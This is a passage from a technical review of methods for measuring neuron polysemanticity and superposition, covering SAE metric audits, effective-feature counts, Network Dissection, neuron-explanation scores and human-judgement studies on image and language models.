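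Nobody can compute P for a real model, so the paper derives a consistency condition for the metrics researchers use instead. Requiring an SAE to rebuild activations accurately with few active entries increases the pressure to combine concepts. So if one SAE uses no more active entries than another and has no larger error, it should be more polysemantic.

The paper tests this in two ways. The violation rate is the share of such pairs that a metric puts in the wrong order, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The rank correlation measures whether polysemanticity, according to the metric, falls across all the SAEs as the number of active entries and the error rise, and its ideal value is 1.

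The paper applies both tests to nine metrics from SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, using SAEs trained on activations of the language model Gemma. Gemma has no planted concepts, so the audit checks the metrics against a prediction derived from known concepts rather than against the concepts themselves. The table shows five of the nine metrics. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of their largest entries, while ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep most entries at zero.

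| Metric | Violation rate, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU | Rank correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse Probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

No metric clearly passed. The paper finds weak agreement only on the TopK SAEs, and only for Sparse Probing, which checks whether a few SAE entries are enough to predict a labelled property, and Splitting, which checks whether the SAE has divided one concept among several entries. Absorption also barely meets both thresholds on the TopK SAEs, but the paper counts it as no better than guessing. On the ReLU SAEs, all nine metrics have a negative rank correlation.

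AutoInterp did worst, although it takes by far the most compute. It uses a language model to describe what activates an entry, then tests how well that description predicts which other texts activate the entry.

According to the paper, its condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a metric that meets it may still not measure polysemanticity. For example, a score that fell whenever the number of active entries or the error rose would pass both tests perfectly without using any information about concepts.

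Failing the tests doesn't prove that a metric is inaccurate either. The theorem behind them concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within given limits on active entries and error. Loosening the limits can't raise this minimum, whatever the score measures, because every SAE allowed before is still allowed. But the tests compare individual trained SAEs, and for those the prediction holds only if each one is about as monosemantic as its limits permit. A badly trained SAE might use more entries, have a larger error and also be more polysemantic, in which case even a perfectly accurate metric would produce a violation. AutoInterp's results are worrying, but they don't show that its descriptions are wrong.

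### Effective features and the dropout experiment

Researchers can also use SAEs to estimate how many features a whole layer represents. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculate an effective number of features, F, by exponentiating the entropy of a set of shares, as is done for a neuron's effective number of classes. Here, each share is one SAE entry's fraction of the total activation of all entries over many inputs. Dividing F by the number of neurons, N, gives the measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

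For example, if five entries are equally active in a layer of two neurons, F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. If their shares are 40%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 5%, F is about 3.5 and ψ is about 1.8, although there are still five features. Rare features count for less. This is a slight drawback in a measure of superposition, because superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

Bereska and colleagues tested ψ on 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 features into five neurons. Feature sparsity ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. They calculated a reference value for the amount of superposition directly from each model's weights. Then they trained an SAE with 40 entries on the model's activations and calculated ψ from the SAE alone, as one would for a real network. The two values correlated at 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights matched the reference almost perfectly on the toy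 models' own weights. It failed on the SAEs' weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of between 1 and 4.

This is good evidence that ψ can rank small models by how much superposition they have. It is weaker evidence about the number of features, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value. The estimate also depends on the SAE. In another experiment, F levelled off as the SAE got larger only when the penalty on active entries was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the SAE kept splitting features into smaller ones and F kept rising. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

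They also tried to check the measure with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. For programs that sort or reverse a sequence, they compressed the network's activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. In the reversal task, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1, but further compression made performance collapse without raising ψ. They suspect that these tasks use most of their features on most inputs, which would rule out superposition. The result is consistent with the measure working, but it doesn't test values above 1.

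The dropout experiment is the most relevant to polysemanticity. Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. According to Bereska and colleagues, Marshall and Kirchner showed that this makes neurons more polysemantic, because features have to be spread over several neurons to be preserved. One might expect superposition to increase too.

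Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 neurons on a task with 12 bits in three groups of four. A separate signal selects one group, and the network has to output whether that group contains an odd number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharper in narrow networks.

Their explanation is that spreading each feature over several neurons uses up capacity, so the layer has room for fewer features. Suppose a layer of four neurons has four features, each on its own neuron. Under dropout, the layer might keep only three, with A on neurons 1 and 2, B on neurons 2 and 3, and C on neurons 3 and 4. Neurons 2 and 3 are now polysemantic, even though the layer represents fewer features than before and has no superposition.

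This is possible in principle, so ψ can't substitute for a measure of polysemantic neurons. It's less certain that this happened in these networks. Bereska and colleagues didn't count the features on each neuron, and they present the explanation as a proposal. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have learned less. Dropout might also change the typical size of the activations, which would change how strongly the SAE's fixed penalty affects them.

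### A sparse teacher and a dense student

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a model without superposition could serve as ground truth for studying ordinary models, even if it performed worse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried something close to this by training a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP block in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on for any token. With so many neurons and so few active at once, each neuron can specialise.

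To check that the neurons had specialised, Korznikov and colleagues ran AutoInterp on 100 of them. Its descriptions correctly predicted whether a neuron was active on a piece of text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model of similar quality and 50% for guessing. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. AutoInterp is the same kind of metric that did worst in the audit of SAEs, but the large gap in scores and the manual inspection make it more convincing here. The neurons' meanings still depend on interpretation.

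They then used the middle layer's MLP block as a teacher. The student was an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. It learned to reproduce the teacher's output for each input, with a normalised error of about 8%. Because the student has an eighth as many neurons as the teacher, it has to pack the teacher's features into fewer neurons.

To match the two sets of neurons, Korznikov and colleagues took each teacher neuron and averaged every student neuron's activation over the tokens on which that teacher neuron was active. They rescaled the averages to add up to 1, which shows how the teacher neuron is distributed over the student's neurons. They did the same in reverse for each student neuron.

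About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of a typical teacher neuron's total, while about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a student neuron's total. For instance, of the four teacher neurons with the most influence on student neuron 310, one was active on "own" and promoted body parts, one was active on "they" and promoted verbs, one was active on "together" and promoted the words "again" and "in", and one was active on "upon" and promoted expressions of time.

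The figure of 150 doesn't mean that each student neuron represents 150 unrelated concepts, because some teacher neurons may well have related meanings, and a student neuron with a low level of background activation will match many teacher neurons weakly. The two figures are also not independent, since 150 is close to what the other figure and the layer sizes imply. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons links to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, or an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons.

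Korznikov and colleagues also found that teacher neurons often active together mapped to similar sets of student neurons. This fits the argument that SAEs combine concepts that occur together. However, the matching method would produce some of this similarity by itself, because when two teacher neurons are often active together, it averages the student's activations over many of the same tokens for both.

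Their comparison of weights is less vulnerable to this problem. For each student neuron, they averaged the weight vectors of the matching teacher neurons, counting closer matches more heavily. This average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the matches. The student neurons do seem to be partly mixtures of teacher neurons, but the average typically accounts for only about a third (0.60² = 0.36) of the squared length of a student neuron's weight vector.

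Unlike planted features, these features come from text, so they occur together as they do in real stories, and nobody had to decide in advance how many there should be. But the true features are less certain, because Korznikov and colleagues can't be sure that each teacher neuron represents just one concept, even though they know exactly which neurons are active and what each adds to the output. The student also learned from the teacher instead of from text, so an ordinary network of the same size might combine features differently.

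The teacher also provides a demanding test for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the layer's outputs with the correct number of entries (8,192) and the correct number active at once (eight). On average, the SAE direction closest to a teacher neuron's true output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. These results are a reason to be careful about treating SAE entries as the features themselves, although an effective number of features doesn't require exact directions.

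### From planted features to real networks

Failure on planted features counts heavily against a measure because the conditions are favourable. Success is weaker evidence, because most toy models use features that occur independently and correspond to fixed directions. Real features often depend on each other. For example, a picture with a wheel is more likely to contain a road, and every poodle is also a dog.

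Such dependence changes what networks learn. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models tend to put features that occur together at right angles. If a model has too few dimensions to do this, it may combine two of them into one direction that represents their sum. Measuring the network against the list of planted features would then make that direction look polysemantic, even though the network represents the two as a single feature.

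Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks, but they point to some similarities. Real layers also contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the image classifier InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, as the toy models would predict if later layers represent rarer features. These similarities support the account of why polysemantic neurons form, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular statistic can detect these neurons.

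There is even less evidence for the statistics based on class labels. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Bereska and colleagues computed AUROC, label entropy or class variance, and neither the SAE audit nor the teacher-student experiment included them. Using each planted feature as a class label would make the test too easy, because classes and features would then be the same thing and label entropy would count the features on a neuron fairly well. Features such as wheels don't match ImageNet's classes one to one, so a fair test would have to plant features that several classes share and label the inputs only by class.

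## How is a neuron checked against labelled concepts?

Networks trained on photographs have no planted features to check neurons against, so researchers use labelled concepts instead. The standard method, Network Dissection, compares the places in images where a neuron is most active with the places where each concept appears. It can distinguish a neuron that detects wheels from one that responds to both pizzas and violins, but only if wheels have been labelled. However, it usually reports only the best-matching concept for each neuron, which hides polysemanticity.

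### Network Dissection step by step

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first merged five image collections into one, called Broden. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, and hundreds of objects, parts and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

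They then run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position. For each neuron, they find the threshold T that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(a > T) = 0.005

In the earlier example, adding 2 to every activation changed both label entropy and class variance. The same shift raises this threshold by 2, so the same positions exceed it.

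A convolutional neuron's activations form a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, while the labels have the resolution of the image. Bau and colleagues therefore enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between its points. The pixels that reach the threshold make up the neuron's mask.

Finally, they compare this mask with the mask of each concept, using intersection over union:

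IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

Bau and colleagues add up the intersection and union pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. They leave out images that have no labels of the relevant type, because an unlabelled wheel would otherwise count as a mistake by a wheel detector. If the IoU is above 0.04, they call the neuron a detector for the concept. This is a low threshold, since two masks of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their pixels. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

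To check the labels, people looked at the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions. The test included only neurons that people had already managed to describe, 194 out of 256 in the last layer, so it probably left out many of the most polysemantic ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, adds that labels for textures were less descriptive than those for higher-level concepts.

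In a second experiment, more relevant to polysemanticity, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the layer contained the same information. Network Dissection therefore measures how well concepts align with individual neurons, as a measure of polysemantic neurons should.

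### Counting a neuron's concepts

Suppose a neuron's mask has 100 pixels in total, summed over the dataset. Two labelled concepts overlap with it.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the concept | 300 | 200 |
| Pixels shared with the neuron's mask | 80 | 15 |
| Pixels in at least one of the two masks | 320 | 285 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Share of the neuron's mask that shows the concept | 80% | 15% |
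| Share of the concept's pixels in the neuron's mask | 27% | 7.5% |

At a cut-off of 0.04, the neuron has two concepts, and at 0.1 it has one. If the two concepts are unrelated, the neuron is polysemantic at the first cut-off and monosemantic at the second. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) used a cut-off of 0.05 for pruned networks, at which concept B only just counts. A comparison of networks should therefore give the count at several cut-offs.

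Bau and colleagues note that a neuron can detect several concepts, but they keep only the one with the highest IoU. They would report the neuron in the example as a detector for A, just as they would a neuron that responded only to A. They summarise a layer by counting the distinct concepts among these best matches, and that count could stay the same even if every neuron in the layer began to detect a second concept.

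Counting all concepts above the cut-off would fix this, but a low count doesn't always mean that a neuron is monosemantic. If a neuron fires on every pixel of k equally large, non-overlapping concepts, and nowhere else, its IoU with each of them is 1/k. With 30 concepts, that is 0.033, so at a cut-off of 0.04 the neuron would be counted as having no concepts, even though it fires on all 30.

In real networks, even the best match is usually poor. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) found an average IoU of only 0.059 between each neuron and its best single concept in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on scenes. If the best concept barely reaches the cut-off, a second one will rarely do so. A change that weakened every match could then lower the average count without making any neuron more specialised. It would help to report how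 many neurons have no concept above the cut-off, along with the two shares in the last rows of the table. In the example with 30 concepts, the neuron's mask covers 100% of each one, which makes the problem obvious.

The neuron's mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, so a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the neuron fires only on that concept (0.5/12.5 = 0.04). Large backgrounds such as sky may therefore be missing from the count.

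Mu and Andreas describe each neuron with a logical formula that can combine several concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They build formulas one concept at a time, keeping the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One neuron that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, including baseball fields and tennis courts, but not to football fields.

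The length of a formula is not a count of concepts either. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite the IoU in a way that makes this easy to see:

IoU = (shared pixels) / (neuron's pixels + concept's pixels outside the neuron's mask)

For concept A, the IoU is 80/(100 + 220) = 0.25. If A and B don't overlap, "A OR B" shares 95 pixels with the neuron's mask, but it also adds B's 185 other pixels to the denominator, so the IoU falls to 95/(100 + 220 + 185) = 0.19. A search for the highest IoU would leave B out, even though B covers 15% of the neuron's mask. In general, adding a non-overlapping concept raises the IoU only if the ratio of its shared pixels to its other pixels is higher than the current IoU. For B, that ratio is 15/185 = 0.08.

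The search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best allowed formula, and found that when concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the earlier explanations were not optimal. Formulas help describe a neuron, but somebody still has to decide whether their concepts belong together.

### Text and images without masks

Network Dissection and its extension to formulas both need masks, and according to *CoSy* (2024) both methods are mainly suitable for convolutional neurons. A second network can draw the masks instead of a person, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) showed for 1,825 concepts in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, but any mistakes it makes then affect the results.

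The other option is to label whole inputs. Mu and Andreas did this for a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their concepts included "the first sentence contains the word *man*", and they calculated the IoU by counting sentence pairs instead of pixels. One neuron responded mainly to "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence. These activities have little in common, but the neuron's activation made the network more likely to answer "contradiction", so the neuron may represent a single clue that the sentences contradict each other.

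With such labels, we can compare a neuron's activations on inputs with and without the concept, using either the difference in means or AUROC with concepts in place of classes. In the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues tested a neuron that Network Dissection had identified as an airplane detector. They used ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. A threshold on the neuron's peak activation separated these two classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracies on images with and without airplanes.

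Because airplanes are rare, a neuron can separate them well from other images and still be activated mostly by other images. Suppose all classes are equally common, and the neuron's activation is above the threshold on 85.6% of airplane images and 14.4% of the others. In 1,000 images, about two airplanes and 144 other images would be above the threshold. Only about 1% of the images that activate the neuron would show an airplane, and the test wouldn't reveal what the others show.

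Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether a concept is present. For a single neuron with activation a, the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wa + b)))

where training sets w and b. Such a probe can only rank inputs by the neuron's activation, in ascending or descending order, so it adds little to discriminability. To measure polysemanticity, one would train a separate probe for each concept and count how many the neuron can predict on new inputs.

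Probes are more useful for groups of neurons. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a probe on all the neurons in a layer, then kept the neurons with the largest weights and trained a new probe on these alone. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy for most types of concept stopped improving at around 50 neurons, while scenes needed only about 15. This shows that single neurons usually carry only part of the available information about a concept, but it doesn't show that each neuron carries several concepts.

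Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each neuron matched best, and found that some neurons were the best match for 20 or more. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because each of the 682 concepts with masks must have a best neuron. The first layer has only 64 neurons, so they average 10.7 concepts each, even if every match is poor.

For language models, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trains a linear probe with two penalties on its weights, one favouring the use of few neurons and one favouring spreading the weight over many. It then ranks neurons by their weights. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that researchers usually evaluate such a ranking with the same probe that produced it. A good result may then reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons. A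 neuron could also get a large weight because it helps cancel another neuron's unrelated response. A probe on many neurons is therefore weak evidence that any one of them responds to the concept.

### Which scores pass basic tests

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scores for how well a concept describes a neuron by changing the labels of the concept that fits best. The missing-labels test removes half of them at random, which makes the description too narrow, and the extra-labels test doubles their number, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often several of the scores fell noticeably, averaged over vision and language models.

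| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUROC (activation predicts concept) | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of highly active inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only five scores passed every test: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and AUPRC, which is similar to AUROC but works better for rare concepts. F1 and IoU always rank concepts in the same order. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists the AUROC in the table as "inverse AUC". The version it calls "AUC", in which the concept predicts the activation, passed the first test but failed the second.

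Most failures occur because concepts are rare, which is also why the cat-and-dog neuron looked like a cat neuron among 1,000 classes. If a neuron is active on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that contain a concept, removing half of the labels lowers its AUROC only from 1 to 0.99975, whereas its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is.

The share of highly active inputs that contain the concept failed for a different reason. This measure matches the common practice of showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether a description fits. If a neuron responds only to pets, all its top images also fit the description "animal", so the broader description also gets a perfect score. Correlation also failed the second test when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most.

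These tests check whether one description of a neuron is complete, which is slightly different from counting its concepts. The cat-and-dog neuron has a high AUROC for both animals, so counting every concept with a high AUROC would correctly find two. Its IoU is 0.5 for each animal if they are equally common, and would be lower with each further concept the neuron responded to. To count concepts, it therefore makes sense to find candidates using AUROC or the share of a concept's inputs that activate the neuron, then use a score that passes the tests to check how well the candidates together explain the activations.

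*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tested whether the scores rank correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, the results were 0.88 for correlation, 0.81 for IoU, 0.76 for AUROC and 0.09 for Spearman's rank correlation. Because each final-layer neuron is trained to represent one class, these results are limited evidence of how well the scores work on polysemantic neurons.

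### What labels leave open

Even a perfect score would depend on the list of concepts. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and their formulas, they judged 40 (31%) to be polysemantic. Another 28 had formulas with seemingly unrelated words but responded to something coherent. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a detector for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Anyone judging the formulas by their words alone would have called 68 neurons polysemantic. The list also determines the level of detail, since the sports-field neuron has one concept if "sports field" is on the list and many if only the individual kinds are.

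Concepts that occur together cause a different problem, because a neuron that detects one also overlaps with the other. Most wheel pixels in pictures of cars also have the label "car". If wheels make up a tenth of all car pixels and appear nowhere else, a perfect wheel detector has an IoU of 1 with "wheel" and 0.1 with "car", so it is counted as having two concepts at a cut-off of 0.04. One could check whether the neuron still overlaps with "car" when the wheel pixels are removed. Labels for whole images don't allow this, so the only solution there is to find images of cars without visible wheels and of wheels without cars. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) raises the same issue with a neuron that might respond to planes or only to planes in the sky.

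Network Dissection also ignores the weakest 99.5% of activations. Fong and Vedaldi found that even the neuron that best matched a concept stayed below this threshold in many images of the concept. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divided the non-zero activations of neurons in ResNet-18 into five ranges and found a formula for each range. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. In a sample of 128 neurons, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, although they warn that this judgement is subjective.

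That figure may be too high, because weak activations don't always mean anything. For 93% of neurons, the lowest range got a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", as it did in untrained networks. But *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking lower activations changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. The lower ranges probably contain many more activations, so each one may matter less, but ignoring them all could hide a second concept. Adding ranges and concepts also makes the result harder to interpret. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that five ranges with three concepts each give 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways.

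Labels can't replace the interventions that Barez and colleagues' definition requires. Antverg and Belinkov found that the information a language model encodes differs from the information it uses. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested what a scene classifier uses by setting neurons to zero. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four set to zero, the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important neurons reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

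Tests of a neuron against labelled concepts have to look at each concept separately. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a neuron whose removal lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but affected some classes much more than others.

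## Do the measures agree with concept labels and human judgement in trained networks?

In trained networks, different measures often pick out different neurons, and few tests compare the measures with labelled concepts or human judgement. Some of these tests show only that a score is higher than chance, and others that it follows the categories of a dataset. A score can pass either kind of test without measuring how many concepts a neuron responds to.

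### Different measures on the same network

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, compared three ways of finding the neurons in a language model that matter most for a concept, using short texts each labelled with one emotion. The first method ranks neurons by their average absolute activation on texts with the target emotion. The second ranks them by the sum of the differences between their mean activations for different emotions. The third trains a linear probe to predict the emotion and ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. The researchers then set the top 30% of neurons in each ranking to zero and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

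| Ranking | GPT-2, target emotion | GPT-2, other emotions | Llama, target emotion | Llama, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute activation | 73.5 | 10.3 | 80.5 | 51.1 |
| Differences in means | 52.4 | 8.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| Probe weights | 5.2 | 1.8 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

The loss for the target emotion in GPT-2 ranges from 5 to 74 points across the three methods, so they can't all have picked the same neurons. The ranking that caused the largest loss isn't necessarily the most accurate. Setting a neuron to zero changes the network more if its activation is large, whatever the neuron responds to, so this test favours the first method.

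### What each kind of check can show

Researchers can check a measure against a null, which is data they have scrambled so that any remaining pattern is due to chance. If real neurons score higher than scrambled ones, the measure reflects some structure in the real neurons' responses, but that structure may not be polysemanticity.

Researchers can also check a measure against class labels, which give each input one category. This check shows whether the measure follows the dataset's categories, but it can't distinguish the wheel detector from the neuron for pizzas and violins, because both respond to six classes.

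Only concept labels record what an input contains, and human judgement is the closest substitute. People can look at the images that activate a neuron and say how many themes they see. Their answers aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but they can look at only a few images.

The last two kinds of check are easy to confuse because papers on language models often call class labels "concepts". Haider and colleagues call "business" and "sports" concepts, but each news article in their data has exactly one such label. A neuron that responded to place names in every kind of article would seem to respond to all the topics.

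### The Polysemanticity Index and its null

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) introduces an index for convolutional networks and applies it to ResNet-50. For each channel, the method takes the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, turns each patch into a vector, so that patches with similar content get similar vectors. An algorithm then sorts the vectors into two to five clusters, and three scores describe the result.

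The first score measures how well the clusters separate. If a is a patch's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all patches. The second score measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels. The third uses CLIP to compare each cluster with 1,602 short texts, and takes the gap between the best and second-best match. A large gap means that the cluster has one clear name.

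Gupta and Kumar compare each score with its values on 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtract the mean of those values from the score, divide by their standard deviation, and convert the result z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product of the three converted scores, so its chance level is 0.5³ = 0.125.

The index separated channels in the network's last stage from the null with an AUROC of 0.987, and those in the stage before with 0.940. A real channel therefore almost always had a higher index than a scrambled one. But a channel can have a higher index because its patches show one kind of object from two angles, so these results don't mean that nearly all of the channels are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar's example of a more monosemantic channel, which responds consistently to dog faces, comes from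 the same last stage.

The null for the cluster score also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all of a channel's vectors together and clustering them again. The silhouette depends only on the distances between vectors, which a rotation doesn't change, so the rotated vectors should get the same score as the originals, putting every channel at chance. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that this score separates real channels from the null perfectly in the last stage, with an AUROC of 1.000. They may have rotated each vector separately, which would break up the clusters, but that isn't the method they describe. The other two scores, with AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.874 in that stage, don't depend on this null.

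The naming score measures whether each cluster has a clear name, but not whether the names differ. Two clusters that both match "dog" much better than any other text would get a high score. Multiplying the three scores is supposed to prevent a high index unless all three are high. But if the first two are perfect and the third is at chance, the index is still 0.5, four times its chance level.

The rankings are unstable too. When Gupta and Kumar used the top 40 patches instead of the top 50, the new channel ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. With ten patches, the correlation was 0.21. Using a different text encoder for the naming score also gave a correlation of 0.21, across 200 channels. Anyone looking for the most polysemantic channels would therefore get quite a different list after each change, although Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes.

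Comparisons between whole layers may be more reliable, since errors for single channels partly average out. The median index in the last stage was higher than the index of three-quarters of the channels in the stage before. However, this may not mean that later neurons mix more concepts, because channels that respond to recognisable objects will tend to get a higher index whether or not they are more polysemantic. One of the three scores uses class labels, and 200 of the 267 concepts behind the naming score are class names. High-scoring channels in the last stage respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, while those in the stage before respond to textures such as fur and stripes.

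Gupta and Kumar also intervened on ten high-scoring channels. Activation rose by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range, when they replaced the most activating patch in an image with another from the same cluster, and fell when they used a patch from the other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real features of the channel. But patches in the other cluster also strongly activate the channel, so a channel that detects both features should respond well to either. Perhaps a patch activates the channel strongly only in suitable surroundings, in which case the clusters partly reflect context.

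### What people see in the strongest activations

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested their scores on people. SemanticLens also uses a second network to turn a neuron's most activating image patches into vectors. Its clarity score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. For polysemanticity, it divides the vectors into two clusters and adds up those in each, which gives two sums, v₁ and v₂. The score is

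polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

This accounts for how closely related the clusters are. For example, if the vectors for cats and dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a neuron that responds to both gets a score of 0.2. If the similarity between cats and trucks is 0.3, a neuron that responds to cats and trucks gets 0.7. Label entropy would be the same for both neurons.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the polysemanticity study, participants looked at the 20 patches that most activated a neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The researchers scored "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. They used six sets of 28 neurons from three versions of the network.

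The computed scores agreed well with participants' judgements, with correlations above 0.74. The polysemanticity score also did better than two alternatives, clarity alone and the increase in clarity after clustering. This is much better evidence than beating a null, because participants judged the same property the score is supposed to measure.

The correlations may be somewhat too high because of how Dreyer and colleagues excluded careless participants. They used control questions that showed patches either from one neuron or from a mixture of two, and dropped participants who got fewer than 72% right, which left 85 of 108 sets of answers. But they chose neurons with high clarity scores for these questions. Seeing two themes in such a neuron counted as a wrong answer, so the filter partly selected people who agreed with the computed scores. Some filter was probably necessary, since Mechanical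 Turk participants have an incentive to finish quickly.

The human score also depends on how the answers were coded. If everyone saw no common theme in a neuron's patches, the neuron got the same score as one on which people were evenly split between one theme and two. But a neuron with 20 unrelated patches might be the most polysemantic.

An embedding also reflects assumptions about which images are similar. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet-50 that detects a mop-like texture, which the network uses to recognise both mops and Komondors, a dog breed whose coat looks like a mop. A person looking at the patches might well see one theme, but label entropy would be computed over two classes, and a network that groups images by meaning could place mops and dogs far apart.

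Dreyer and colleagues then used their scores to compare training methods. Dropout made the neurons of VGG-13, an older image classifier, clearer and more redundant, but had little effect on two ResNets. This seems to conflict with Marshall and Kirchner's finding that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Both could be right if dropout makes a neuron's strongest activations more uniform while its weaker ones mix more features.

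### Second behaviours that are easy to miss

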